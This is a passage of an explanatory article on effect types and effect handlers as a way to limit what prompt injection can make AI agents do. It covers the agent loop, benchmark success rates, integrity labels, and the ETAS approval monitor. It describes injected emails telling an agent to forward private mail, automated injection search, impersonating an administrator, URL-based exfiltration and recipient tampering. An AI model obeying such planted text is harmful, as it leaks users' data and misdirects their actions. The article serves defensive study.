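# Effect types and effect handlers as a limit on what injected text can make an AI agent do

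## What can injected text make an agent do?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act on a user's behalf, such as by searching a mailbox, sending a message, editing a file or paying a bill. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. In prompt injection, someone plants text in such material (an email, a web page, a shared document), hoping the agent will follow it as an instruction.

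Developers have mostly responded to injected text by training models to ignore planted instructions and by filtering inputs and outputs. Another approach is to restrict what the surrounding software will carry out, whatever the model outputs. Developers can do this with effect types and effect handlers, two techniques from programming-language research. An effect type lists in advance which outside actions a piece of code may request, and an effect handler determines what happens when the code requests one.

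### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. A fairly simple program, the agent loop, turns that text into actions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. The program assembles a message history. It opens with a system message, in which the developer sets out the agent's role, and continues with the user's request. Descriptions of the available tools go along with it.
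2. The model receives the history and produces either an answer for the user or a proposed tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to pass to it.
3. If the model has proposed a tool call, ordinary software executes it. The model has no part in this step, and the software is free to refuse.
4. The program appends the tool's result to the history and sends the longer history back to the model.
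5. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

The following sections use a slightly adapted example from Costa and colleagues. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails on Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. On the first pass, the model proposes a call to read the mailbox, and the software returns five emails. On the second pass, the model writes a summary and proposes a call to `Mail.send`, with the manager's address as the recipient and the summary as the body. But one of the emails came from a stranger and contains an instruction to drop the task and forward private mail to the stranger's address.

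### Why the planted sentence works

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the software flattens the message history, a list with a role attached to each entry, into a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) before the model receives it. Only special markers separate the user's turn from a tool's result, and the model processes a sentence from the stranger's email with the same machinery as a sentence from the user.

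Conventional software usually keeps data separate from commands. A mail program, for example, displays the body of an email but has no way to run the words in it as commands. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces agents' vulnerability to the lack of this separation: ordinary programs receive different inputs through isolated interfaces, while an agent holds inputs of every trust level in one shared context. Training helps a model respect the markers between trusted and untrusted text, but only partly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, still lists the failure to reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text as a basic weakness of current models.

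A developer also can't simply tell the model to disregard everything in the emails, because the summary has to depend on them. Some requests even ask the agent to act on what it finds, as when a user tells it to complete today's items in a to-do list. The model then has to follow the instructions in the data that the user meant it to follow and reject the others.

An attacker can automate the search for effective wording. Hofer and colleagues had one model write injections, a second score the agent's reaction, and the first revise its attempts. This method succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 5% of the time against OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. One injection that worked on Qwen3-4B posed as a high-priority directive from an administrator. Hofer and colleagues also found injections that worked across tasks they had not optimised for, so an attacker need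 not know the victim's task. Anthropic points out in its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 that an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes and, if the injection works, compromise every agent that summarises it.

### Three kinds of harm

What the stranger gains depends on which part of the agent's behaviour the planted text controls. It helps to keep three cases apart.

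- **The attacker chooses the action.** The agent forwards private mail to the stranger, which is something the user never asked for.
- **The attacker chooses the arguments.** The agent sends the Project X summary, as the user asked, but to the stranger's address and not the manager's.
- **The attacker changes only the content.** The agent sends a summary to the manager, and the summary reports that the project is on schedule when the other four emails report a delay.

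The body of a message is also an argument of `Mail.send`, but it is worth distinguishing from the recipient. The recipient determines where the message goes, while the user expected the body's content to come from the emails.

These harms need different defences. A rule that forbids forwarding blocks the unrequested action but not the wrong recipient, because the task requires the agent to send mail. Adding a rule that fixes the recipient still doesn't block the false summary. There is no obvious rule that would, because the user wanted the manager to receive text derived from the emails, and the false summary is also derived from them.

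### How often injections succeed

Most benchmarks have focused on injections meant to make an agent take actions unrelated to the user's request. The widely used AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace, gives the agent an ordinary task in one of them, and hides an instruction for an unrelated action in the data. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran these standard attacks on seven models in or before September 2026, then added attacks that stay close to the user's request. In one banking task, the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0 to a given account. The standard injection is an instruction to change the user's password, while the new ones are instructions to schedule the same payment a day late or raise it to 51.0.

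The table gives the share of cases on AgentDojo in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Unrelated action | Incorrect variant of the task | Harmful variant of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
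| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |

Every model was more vulnerable to the variants than to the unrelated actions, even Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because Gong and colleagues checked whether the state of the simulated world had changed for the unrelated actions, but for most of the variants they checked only whether the agent made the specified call. The model that wrote the variants also knew the user's request and the correct next step, which the sender of a mass email would not know. Many of the "incorrect" outcomes, such as a payment one day late, would not benefit an attacker. However, the attacks were weak. Each was a single plain instruction, fixed in advance and never adapted to the model under test.

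The same team's tests on question answering, summarisation and similar work with documents provide better evidence about altered content. Injections that asked for a wrong but plausible answer succeeded within three attempts in 9.6% of cases for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 51.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Injections that made unrelated requests succeeded in 0.3% and 15.5% of cases, respectively.

Other measurements vary widely depending on the models and attacks tested. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) covers 19 models, some of them old or small. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, with rates of 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Developers' own figures for their leading models are lower. TechRepublic, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), reported that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time when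 they arrived through tools or outside content, and about 0.05% of the time when they came directly through the chat. Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 5 is the lowest. According to The Decoder, in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios when the model ran as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time.

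Training and filtering have made injection much harder, and a user of a well-defended agent may never meet a successful attack. But they do not reliably limit what injected text can make an agent do, because attackers can retry and choose their targets. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that when Gray Swan invited 464 people to attack 13 leading models, they made more than 272,000 attempts and broke every model at least once. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed another test, in which some 6,000 attacks all failed. He accepted that the training appeared to work, but still advised against deploying an agent where one injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

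### Provenance and integrity labels

Software outside the model can track where data came from, although it cannot judge whether a sentence is malicious any better than the model can. The provenance of a piece of data is its origin and the sources that influenced it. The provenance of the Project X summary consists of the user, whose request shaped it, and the senders of all five emails.

Often a coarser record, called an integrity label, is enough. The label is U (untrusted) if an untrusted source could have influenced the data, and T (trusted) otherwise. In the running example, the system message and the user's request are labeled T, and all incoming email is labeled U. Even an honest progress report from a supplier is labeled U, because the label records who could have influenced the text, not whether the text is malicious.

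When a program derives new data from several sources, the result takes the least trusted label among them. Writing ⊔ for the combination of two labels, the whole rule is:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

One untrusted email among five is therefore enough to make the summary U, and adding more trusted material never brings it back to T.

Costa and colleagues apply this rule to the agent loop. At the start the history is T, so the model's proposal to read the mailbox is also T. When the emails join the history, it becomes U. Everything the model produces after that is U, because the software cannot determine precisely which parts of the history influenced an output. Suppose the software allows a consequential action, meaning one that changes the world or sends information out, only if the call and all its arguments are T. It then blocks the attempt to forward private mail, but it also blocks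 the legitimate message to the manager, because the model proposed that message from the same history and so it is also U.

Costa and colleagues suggest a finer rule that treats the parts of a call separately. The decision to send a message and the choice of recipient would both have to be T, while the body could be U. This would rule out the unrequested action and the wrong recipient, but the false summary would still be possible. The agent would also have to be designed so that the emails can't influence the choice of recipient, which is why some systems settle on a plan before the model that chooses the actions receives any untrusted text.

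### Checks before running and during running

A program can enforce rules of this kind at two times. A static check examines code before it runs. Suppose a developer declares that a summarising function may not send mail. A compiler that supports such declarations will reject the function if any path through it could call `Mail.send`. The result holds for every email that might arrive. But the compiler has no information about what the emails will contain, who will send them, or which address the manager uses.

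A run-time check examines each request as the program makes it. In Costa and colleagues' version of the loop, the software inspects a proposed call and its labels immediately before execution, and aborts the run if the call violates the policy. It can compare the actual recipient with the manager's actual address. However, the check covers only the run in progress, and it can block a call halfway through a task, after earlier actions have taken effect.

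Effect types are checked statically, before a program runs, while effect handlers act at run time. A static check has little to examine in the basic agent loop, because the model picks each call as it goes and no complete program exists beforehand. A compiler can still check the software around the model and, in systems where the model writes a whole program before anything runs, that program too.

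Unlike training and filtering, none of these checks requires the model to recognise an attack. Can the software around the model limit the attacker's control over actions, arguments and content even when the model does what the injected text asks?

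## How do effect types and effect handlers work?

An ordinary function type describes what goes into a function and what comes out. For example, `List Email → Text` is the type of a function that takes a list of emails and returns some text. A function that also forwarded every email to a stranger would have the same type. An effect system closes this gap by adding a list of effects, where an effect is anything a program does besides returning a value:

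`List Email → Text ! {Model.infer}`

The part after the exclamation mark is the effect type, which lists the operations, or effects, that the function may request. A function of this type may call a language model but not send mail. If the list is empty (∅), the function may not request any effects.

Java programmers already use a limited effect system, because a Java method must declare certain exceptions it may throw. *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, a paper on making effect systems less verbose, described these checked exceptions as the only effect system widely adopted in industry.

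### How a compiler works out the effects

The compiler derives statements of the form

Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε

which means that, given the variable types listed in Γ, the expression e has type τ and may request the effects ε. It starts from a signature for each operation, giving the type of its argument and the type of its result:

```
Mail.read   : Query → List Email
Model.infer : (Text, List Email) → Text
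Mail.send   : (Address, Text) → Unit
```

`Unit` is the type of a result that carries no information. The rules below are slightly simplified from Lucassen's *Types and Effects* (1987), an MIT doctoral thesis, and Bauer and Pretnar's *An Effect System for Algebraic Effects and Handlers* (2013). The table leaves out Γ where it doesn't change.

| Code | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or variable | v : τ | v : τ ! ∅ |
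| Request | op : A → B and e : A ! ε | op(e) : B ! ε ∪ {op} |
| Sequence | e₁ : A ! ε₁ and, given x : A, e₂ : B ! ε₂ | (let x = e₁ in e₂) : B ! ε₁ ∪ ε₂ |
| Branch | e₀ : Bool ! ε₀, e₁ : τ ! ε₁ and e₂ : τ ! ε₂ | (if e₀ then e₁ else e₂) : τ ! ε₀ ∪ ε₁ ∪ ε₂ |
| Function definition | given x : A, e : B ! ε | (fun x ↦ e) : (A → B ! ε) ! ∅ |
| Function call | f : A → B ! ε and e : A ! ε′ | f(e) : B ! ε ∪ ε′ |

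The branch rule, which Lucassen described as rather conservative, includes the effects of both branches, although only one will run. An agent that sends mail only when the user has ticked a box still has `Mail.send` in its type. An effect type is therefore an upper bound, so the code can request only the operations listed there but might not request all of them.

Defining a function has no effects, because its body hasn't run yet. Lucassen attaches the body's effects to the function's type as a "latent effect", which counts when code calls the function. The latent effect stays with the function when a program stores the function or passes it elsewhere, so the compiler can check effects without first working out which functions will call which.

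The Project X task from the previous example can be written as a short program:

```
report(request, manager) =
  let emails  = Mail.read("Project X")
  let summary = Model.infer(request, emails)
  Mail.send(manager, summary)
```

By the request rule, the three lines have the effects `{Mail.read}`, `{Model.infer}` and `{Mail.send}`. The sequence rule takes their union, so the whole function has the type

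`(Text, Address) → Unit ! {Mail.read, Model.infer, Mail.send}`

Suppose the developer moves the second line into a separate function, `summarise`, and declares that its only effect is `Model.infer`. The compiler rejects `summarise` if the set of effects it computes for the function contains anything else. It accepts a smaller set, because code that requests fewer effects can safely be used wherever more are allowed.

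The declaration turns the effect type into a limit. Bauer and Pretnar call their system descriptive because it infers which operations a program may call but doesn't prescribe them. Lucassen's system instead compares the computed effects with the programmer's declarations.

In a small language called core Eff, a computation that has type A ! ε and terminates either returns a value of type A or calls an operation in the list ε. Bauer and Pretnar proved this and checked the proof by computer. An instruction planted in an email therefore can't add an operation to the list.

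### Functions that take other functions

Programs often pass one function to another. The standard function `map`, for example, applies a given function to every item in a list. Its effects depend on the function it receives, and an effect system can express this with a variable that stands for any set of effects:

`map : ∀ε. (List A, A → B ! ε) → List B ! ε`

Effect polymorphism lets the type of `map` use a variable, ε, for the effects of whatever function it is given. If a program maps `summarise` over five emails, ε becomes `{Model.infer}`. If it maps a function that forwards each email, ε becomes `{Mail.send}`. Without the variable, the developer would need a separate version of `map` for each set of effects, or would have to restrict `map` to functions with no effects.

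The type also limits what `map` itself can do. Its body has to work for every possible ε, so it can't perform a `Mail.send` of its own that its caller would have to handle. Starup, Lhoták and Madsen, who study the effect system of the programming language Flix, add a way to exclude particular effects, so that a function could accept any argument except one that may send mail.

### What happens to a request

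In Bauer and Pretnar's language, an operation only suspends the program, and an effect handler determines what happens next. An effect handler works like an exception handler, except that it can also let the program continue from where it stopped.

Suppose `report` has produced a summary and reaches `Mail.send(manager, summary)`:

1. The program suspends. The language's runtime system packages the rest of the program as a resumption, a function that is waiting for the result of `Mail.send`.
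2. The runtime searches outward from the request for the nearest handler with a clause for `Mail.send`. Any handler without one lets the request pass.
3. The clause receives the manager's address, the summary and the resumption.
4. The clause can deliver the message and resume the program. It can refuse by dropping the resumption, which ends the part of the program inside the handler. Or it can substitute a result, resuming the program without having sent anything.
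5. If the program resumes, it is still inside the same handler, which will receive any later `Mail.send` as well.

Write E[op(v)] for a program whose next step is to request op with argument v, where E is everything that remains to be done. If handler h has a clause for op with the body c, the steps above amount to one rule:

handle E[op(v)] with h ⟶ c, where x = v and resume = (fun y ↦ handle E[y] with h)

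Because of the second `handle`, h also handles any operations the resumed program requests. *No value restriction is needed for algebraic effects and handlers* (2016) explains that handlers of this kind are called deep. The clause c runs outside h, so any operation it requests goes to a handler further out.

Handling an operation also changes the type. If the program has effects ε and the handler's clauses have effects ε′, the result has the effects (ε \ {op}) ∪ ε′. The handled operation disappears from the list unless a clause calls it again, so the outer type may no longer show that the program called the operation for sending mail.

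### Different handlers for the same program

A developer can run `report` under different handlers without changing a line of it. Three possible clauses for `Mail.send` are:

```
production:
  Mail.send(to, body), resume ↦
    deliver(to, body)
    resume(())

dry run:
  Mail.send(to, body), resume ↦
    write_log(to, body)
    resume(())

ask the user:
  Mail.send(to, body), resume ↦
    if approve(to, body)
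    then { Mail.send(to, body); resume(()) }
    else ()
```

The production handler calls `deliver`, trusted code that connects to the mail server. The dry-run handler only records the message, then resumes with `()`, the same empty result that real delivery would give. A test could also handle `Mail.read` by resuming with five stored emails, one containing an injection, so the developer can see what the agent tries to send. The third handler shows the user the actual recipient and text, and ends the program if the user declines.

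Handlers can also count operations. *Handling Algebraic Effects* (Plotkin and Pretnar, 2013) describes a handler that lets a program print a fixed number of characters, then silently discards further output while the program continues. The same technique could cap the number of messages an agent sends in one run.

The order of the handlers matters. After the user approves a message, the third clause requests `Mail.send` again, and this request goes outward, so the asking handler has to sit inside the production handler. If the developer nests them the other way round, the production handler receives each request first and delivers it without asking the user. *Effekt* (Brachthäuser, Schuster and Ostermann, 2019), a paper on a handler library for Scala, shows how much the order can matter, using a program that tosses a coin and may drop it. With one nesting, the program returns a list of three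 outcomes (heads, tails and a dropped coin), but with the handlers swapped, a single dropped coin discards the whole list.

Untrusted code can safely define some handlers, but not the outermost one. A plug-in that wraps its own handler around part of the program can change a message's recipient before passing the message on, or answer an approval request from the code it wraps with a false "yes". But the plug-in still has to make a request to reach the mail server, and a trusted handler further out can check the final recipient. If the plug-in supplied the outermost handler, it would need direct access to the mail server, and no handler outside it could make that check. Trusted code outside the plug-in should therefore ask for approval as well as check the recipient.

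An agent's tool calls already resemble requests to a handler. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) uses effects and handlers to generalise tool use in a Python system called Nightjar. In one example, a user types "Exit, please" while a program runs a loop. The model requests the value of the variable holding the user's text, and the handler looks it up and resumes the model. The model then requests a jump out of the loop. This time the handler makes the jump and cancels the rest of the model's work, which ordinary tool calling doesn't provide for.

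Nightjar was built for convenience. On the team's benchmarks, its programs were on average 39.6% shorter than hand-written equivalents and at least as accurate, and they took between 0.4 and 4.3 times as long to run. Nightjar lets the model read and write the program's variables directly, which would give injected text more to influence. Handlers alone don't make a system restrictive, because the developer can write clauses that grant as much as they like.

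### Resuming more than once

Plotkin and Pretnar's handlers can use a resumption any number of times, which is useful for search. For example, a handler can answer a yes-or-no choice with "yes", run the rest of the program, and go back to try "no" if the first attempt fails.

Resuming a program more than once is dangerous when the rest of the program acts on the outside world. Suppose a handler for `Model.infer` obtains two draft summaries and resumes `report` once with each, intending to keep the better result. The rest of `report` includes `Mail.send`, so the manager receives two emails, and discarding one result afterwards doesn't recall its email. The handler should compare the drafts first and resume `report` only once, with the better one.

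Some languages allow only one resumption, and a type system can also track how many occur. Van Rooij's *A substructural type and effect system* does this to determine which compiler optimisations are safe. A developer could use the same information to require that any program containing a consequential action resumes at most once.

### Where the techniques came from

Lucassen and Gifford's *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988) used effects to help run code in parallel, and neither effect types nor effect handlers began as a defence against attackers. Two pieces of code can safely run at the same time if neither writes to memory that the other uses. To check this, Lucassen and Gifford used effects that described what code might do to particular regions of memory. Much later research used effects only inside compilers. *Remarks on Algebraic Reconstruction of Types and Effects* (2026) points out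 that an early system by Jouvelot and Gifford did show effects to programmers, including effect polymorphism, long before this attracted wider interest.

Handlers came from mathematical work on the meaning of programs. Gordon Plotkin and John Power proposed describing effects by the operations that cause them, together with equations that the operations obey. For a memory cell, one equation would be that reading a value immediately after writing it returns the value written. Raising an exception fits this scheme as an operation, but catching one does not. Plotkin and Pretnar solved this problem by treating a handler as a new interpretation of the operations, then extended the idea from exceptions to other effects. They published a first version in 2009.

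One of their examples, written in a notation for communicating processes, does look like access control. Its handler halts any process that attempts an action with a given name and allows all other actions. Bauer and Pretnar later combined handlers with effect types, so that a compiler could work out which operations a handler removes.

### Effects as capabilities

So far, code has requested an operation by name and the runtime has found a handler for it. Another design makes the permission itself a value. A capability is an unforgeable value that code must hold in order to perform an effect. In Brachthäuser and colleagues' Scala library, a handler creates a capability and passes it to the program as an extra argument. With the type notation slightly simplified, `report` becomes:

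`report(request, manager)(mail, model) : Unit / {mail, model}`

The arguments `mail` and `model` let the function act, and the set at the end records that it uses them. A function can't send a message if it never receives `mail` and can't reach it through anything else it holds. The types also stop a program from using a capability after its handler has finished.

Brachthäuser, Schuster and Ostermann developed this into a separate language in 2020, also called Effekt. Under their "contextual" reading, an effect type lists the capabilities that a function requires from its caller, whereas the traditional reading treats it as a list of the effects that the function may have.

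The difference matters when developers rely on the types for security. Suppose `eachEmail` takes a function and applies it to every message, and a developer passes it a function that forwards mail. In Effekt, both functions can have an empty effect list, because the forwarding function gets the mail capability from the code around its definition. Brachthäuser and colleagues call such a function contextually pure, and stress that it may still have side effects. An empty effect list in Effekt means that the function needs no further capabilities from its caller, so the function may still be able to send mail.

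In exchange, the code between a request and its handler can't intercept the request, because each request goes to the handler that created the capability. If the runtime searched for the nearest handler instead, `eachEmail` could install its own handler for `Mail.send` and intercept the forwarded messages.

The 2020 language forbids programs from returning functions or storing them in data structures, so that capabilities cannot outlive their handlers. *Effects, capabilities, and boxes* (Brachthäuser, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) lifts this restriction by wrapping a function in a box whose type records which capabilities the function may use. This record is called a capture set. The forwarding function's capture set would include `mail`, which its empty effect list left out. Capture checking in Scala is based on a similar idea.

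### Handlers in Python and the need for complete mediation

Wang (2025), in *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts*, brought handlers to ordinary Python scripts to separate a script's logic from the way it calls a language model. For example, a script that asks for research topics and then for a description of each can run unchanged with live calls, parallel calls, or answers replayed from a recording. Wang's handlers resume a program only once, because resuming it more than once would require a modified Python runtime.

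Wang tested speed on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The script had a model propose and score partial solutions. One set of handlers ran the calls to the model one after another, and the other ran them in parallel.

| Input | Sequential (seconds) | Parallel (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 10, 13 | 412.57 | 36.93 | 11.17× |
| 2, 10, 10, 13 | 458.03 | 34.16 | 13.41× |
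| 5, 6, 8, 13 | 464.54 | 35.01 | 13.27× |

Wang reports an average speedup of 10.88× for the parallel version. That can't be the average of these three rows, since each is higher. Their mean is about 12.6×. The speedup comes from making calls in parallel. A programmer could also arrange that without handlers, but with handlers the script itself doesn't have to change.

The study offers no evidence about security, and Wang doesn't present it as a defence. A security guarantee would require complete mediation, which means that every outside action passes through the checked operations. Core Eff meets this condition by design, because its programs can have effects only through operations. Python doesn't meet it, because a script can import a standard library and contact a mail server directly, without any handler receiving a request. Wang's puzzle script prints its results with an ordinary `print`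 call, outside any handler. Printing this way is harmless here, but an agent could send mail the same way.

Even a language with effect types can leave such gaps if it lets programs call unchecked libraries. Brachthäuser and colleagues note that their Scala library is only as safe as Scala itself. A developer who wants to use Python handlers as a security boundary has to block the routes that bypass them some other way. One option is to run the script in a process with no network access or passwords, and put the production handlers in a separate process that the script can reach only by sending requests.

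## Does limiting an agent's effects stop injected text by itself?

Limiting an agent's effects stops some injections completely but does nothing about others. A summariser without `Mail.send` in its effect type can't send mail, whatever the emails it reads contain. But an agent that is allowed to send mail can still send it to the attacker, because an effect type lists operations and doesn't restrict their arguments.

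### Actions outside the bound

The function `summarise` can request only `Model.infer`, even if a planted instruction takes complete control of the model. But this guarantee covers only `summarise`. If the caller passes the summary to an ordinary agent loop that can send mail, the summary may contain the planted instruction, and the model in that loop may follow it.

Operations that seem only to read can also send information out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models an agent that looks up its user's account number, reads an email and displays a summary, and that also has a tool for fetching web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site with the account number in the web address, so the request sends the number to the attacker's server. With only the mailbox tool or only the fetching tool, the agent leaks nothing. A developer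 therefore can't judge the operations in an effect list one at a time.

Dongol's remedy is a "fence", which withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. To define what a fence achieves, Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys planted text. An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also has every leak it has. Dongol proved, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that any agent with a fixed plan is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call.

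The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that the attacker can't observe timing, and that when the model obeys injected text doesn't depend on private data or on which calls the software has refused. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injection that deletes files without revealing anything. The restriction also has to take effect early enough. If the plan withdraws the sending tool just after the agent reads the email, an injected call can run before the withdrawal and reveal any private data the agent already held.

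Effect types can enforce a similar limit before the program runs, if the developer puts everything that follows the read into a function whose type leaves out the dangerous operations. Either way, the agent can no longer send anything after reading, so it can't do the Project X task, which requires it to read the emails before writing to the manager.

Experiments with tool filters show roughly how well this kind of restriction works in practice. In a tool filter, a model reads the task description before the agent starts work and limits the agent to the tools the task needs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that a filter cut the success rate of attacks from 45.7% to 6.5% on 76 test tasks. Without attacks, the agent completed 69.7% of the tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it. A classifier that looked for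 injections reduced the success rate of attacks almost as much, to 7.9%, but the agent then completed only 42.1% of the tasks. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes adding a tool filter to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The filter prevented many attacks and the agent still produced a patch every time, but the paper calls the filter only a partial fix.

Attacks that still work after an agent's effects are limited often need no extra tools. *GitInject* (2026) covers nine attacks on agents that review proposed code changes, all of which succeeded against an undefended agent. Restricting the agent's tools stopped four. Of the other five, four manipulated the agent's judgement of the code, and one increased the cost of model calls. A review agent has to call a model and deliver a verdict, so any limit that lets it do its job also allows these attacks.

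### Actions inside the bound

The last line of the Project X program sends the summary to an address that the caller supplied before the program read any email:

```
Mail.send(manager, summary)
```

Suppose a developer instead takes the recipient from the summary, using a pure function that returns the first email address in a text:

```
Mail.send(first_address(summary), summary)
```

The stranger can now choose the recipient by getting the model to put an address at the top of the summary. But both versions have the effects `{Mail.read, Model.infer, Mail.send}` and request these operations in the same order, so a compiler that checks only effects must either accept both or reject both.

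Attacks of this kind work well on some models. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 144 test cases in which the agent makes the call that the user wanted, but planted text supplies a value such as the recipient or the amount. Without a defence, the executed call contained the attacker's value in 93.06% of cases for Qwen3.6-27B and 57.64% for GPT-4o. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, reduced the rate to 69.44% for Qwen3.6-27B but did not reduce it for GPT-4o. Both models are much less capable than the best current ones, and Gong and colleagues measured much lower rates for Claude Opus 5 when they tried to alter the details of a requested action.

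Wang and colleagues didn't test effect types, but their attacks use calls that the task itself requires, so a bound loose enough for the task would let the attacks through. Effect types don't record where an argument came from, whereas their own defence traces each argument back to the text that supplied it and checks whether that source may decide the value. This defence reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3.6-27B to 9.03%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 90.28% to 82.64%.

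*ToolFence* (2026) calls this kind of injection a "within-tool attack". Sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of the computer, have the same weakness as effect types. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that sandboxes don't constrain valid application calls made for the wrong purpose. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), they offer little help when the agent is supposed to make web requests. In 95% of the successful attacks in that study, the agent's final answer looked harmless because the damage happened in a tool call.

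Developers can sometimes build an argument, such as the recipient's address, into the operation itself. If trusted code defines `Mail.reportToManager : Text → Unit` with the manager's address fixed inside it, a program limited to that operation can't email anyone else. This doesn't work when the right recipient depends on the emails, as when the user wants a reply sent to everyone who asked a question. Even with a fixed address, injected text could still cause the program to send the manager a false summary.

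### ETAS and its two records

A limit on individual operations also doesn't control their order. A developer may want an agent to ask for approval before it changes anything, including when it delegates the work. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, cite a bug in the coding agent Goose, where the main session required approval for sensitive tools but an agent it started ran them without asking. They designed the programming language ETAS so that a compiler can check such requirements. Tools, agents and workflows in ETAS all carry effect types, which mainstream agent frameworks don't provide.

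Their running example is a program that reviews code. Slightly simplified, its three main parts have these types:

```
read_source : Path → Text  ! {Repo.read}
Reviewer    : Diff → Patch ! {Repo.read}
apply       : Patch → Unit ! {Approval.request, Repo.apply}
```

`Reviewer` is an agent that reads a proposed change and suggests a patch. Its model may call only one tool, `read_source`, and compiler-generated code checks every call the model proposes against this restriction. Text planted in the change therefore can't make `Reviewer` write to the repository, but it can still make `Reviewer` suggest a malicious patch. The patch then goes to the workflow `apply`, which asks a person to approve it and writes it to the repository if they do.

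For every piece of code, the ETAS compiler derives a statement of the form

Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε ▷ A

The set ε is the ordinary effect type. It contains the escaping effects, which are the operations that may reach the caller without a handler intercepting them. The new part, A, is a request summary, which describes all the sequences of operations the code may request. In the table, `;` means "followed by" and `+` means "one or the other".

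| Code | Escaping effects | Request summary |
|---|---|---|
| Request for op | `{op}` | `op` |
| Sequence | `ε₁ ∪ ε₂` | `A₁ ; A₂` |
| Branch | `ε₁ ∪ ε₂` | `A₁ + A₂` |
| Program inside a handler for the operations H | `(ε \ H) ∪ εₕ` | `pref(A ∥ Aₕ*)` |

In the last row, `εₕ` and `Aₕ` describe what the handler's own clauses may do. The clauses may run any number of times (`*`), and their requests may be interleaved with the program's (`∥`). Because a handler may end the program early, `pref` adds every partial sequence. The rule for escaping effects removes the operations in H, but the rule for the summary does not remove any.

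Here g stands for `Approval.request`, w for `Repo.apply` and 1 for the empty sequence. The summary of `apply` is `g ; (1 + w)`. It covers g alone, when the person refuses, and g followed by w.

### Why a dry run could hide a forbidden write

A developer might run part of the program under a dry-run handler, which receives `Repo.apply` and resumes without writing anything. The usual rule for handlers then removes `Repo.apply` from that part's effect type. If someone adds a write under this handler inside `Reviewer`, its effects are still `{Repo.read}`, so the type doesn't show that an agent meant only to read now requests writes.

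The summary still contains the write. In ETAS, developers can attach a rule to an agent or workflow that limits what its summary may contain. The rule for `Reviewer` allows only model calls and repository reads, so the compiler rejects the new version even though no file would have changed.

The intercepted write does no immediate harm, but developers use dry runs to find out what a workflow would do in production. If the rules applied only to unhandled operations, a workflow that writes before asking for approval would pass the check in the dry run and break the rule in production. With the summary, the compiler applies the same rule in both settings.

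### The approval rule

The rule for `apply` requires an approval request before any write. The compiler translates it into a description of the permitted sequences:

`P = (g + w)* ∩ (N* ; (1 + g ; E*))`

Here E stands for any operation and N for any operation except w. The part before ∩ allows only approval requests and writes. The part after it describes a stretch without writes, followed either by nothing or by an approval request and then anything at all. The sequences that satisfy both parts are

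`P = 1 + g ; (g + w)*`

A permitted sequence therefore is empty or begins with an approval request. For example, g, gw, ggw and gww are allowed, while w and wg are not.

The compiler turns P into a monitor, a small state machine that reads requests one at a time:

| Current state | After an approval request | After a write request |
|---|---|---|
| No approval yet | Approved | Rejected |
| Approved | Approved | Approved |
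| Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

Any other operation also leads to Rejected. To check a program before it runs, the compiler works out which states the monitor could be in after each complete sequence in the program's summary. The check has three possible outcomes.

| Summary | Complete sequences | States reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `g ; (1 + w)` | g, gw | Approved | The compiler has proved that the program follows the rule. |
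| `w ; g` | wg | Rejected | The compiler rejects the program. |
| `(g ; w) + (w ; g)` | gw, wg | Approved, Rejected | The compiler accepts the program, but a monitor must watch it at run time. |

The first row is the summary of `apply`, so `apply` passes. It also passes under the dry-run handler, whose clause makes no requests of its own. The summary then covers the empty sequence, g and gw, and P allows all three.

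When the program runs, a request goes through these steps:

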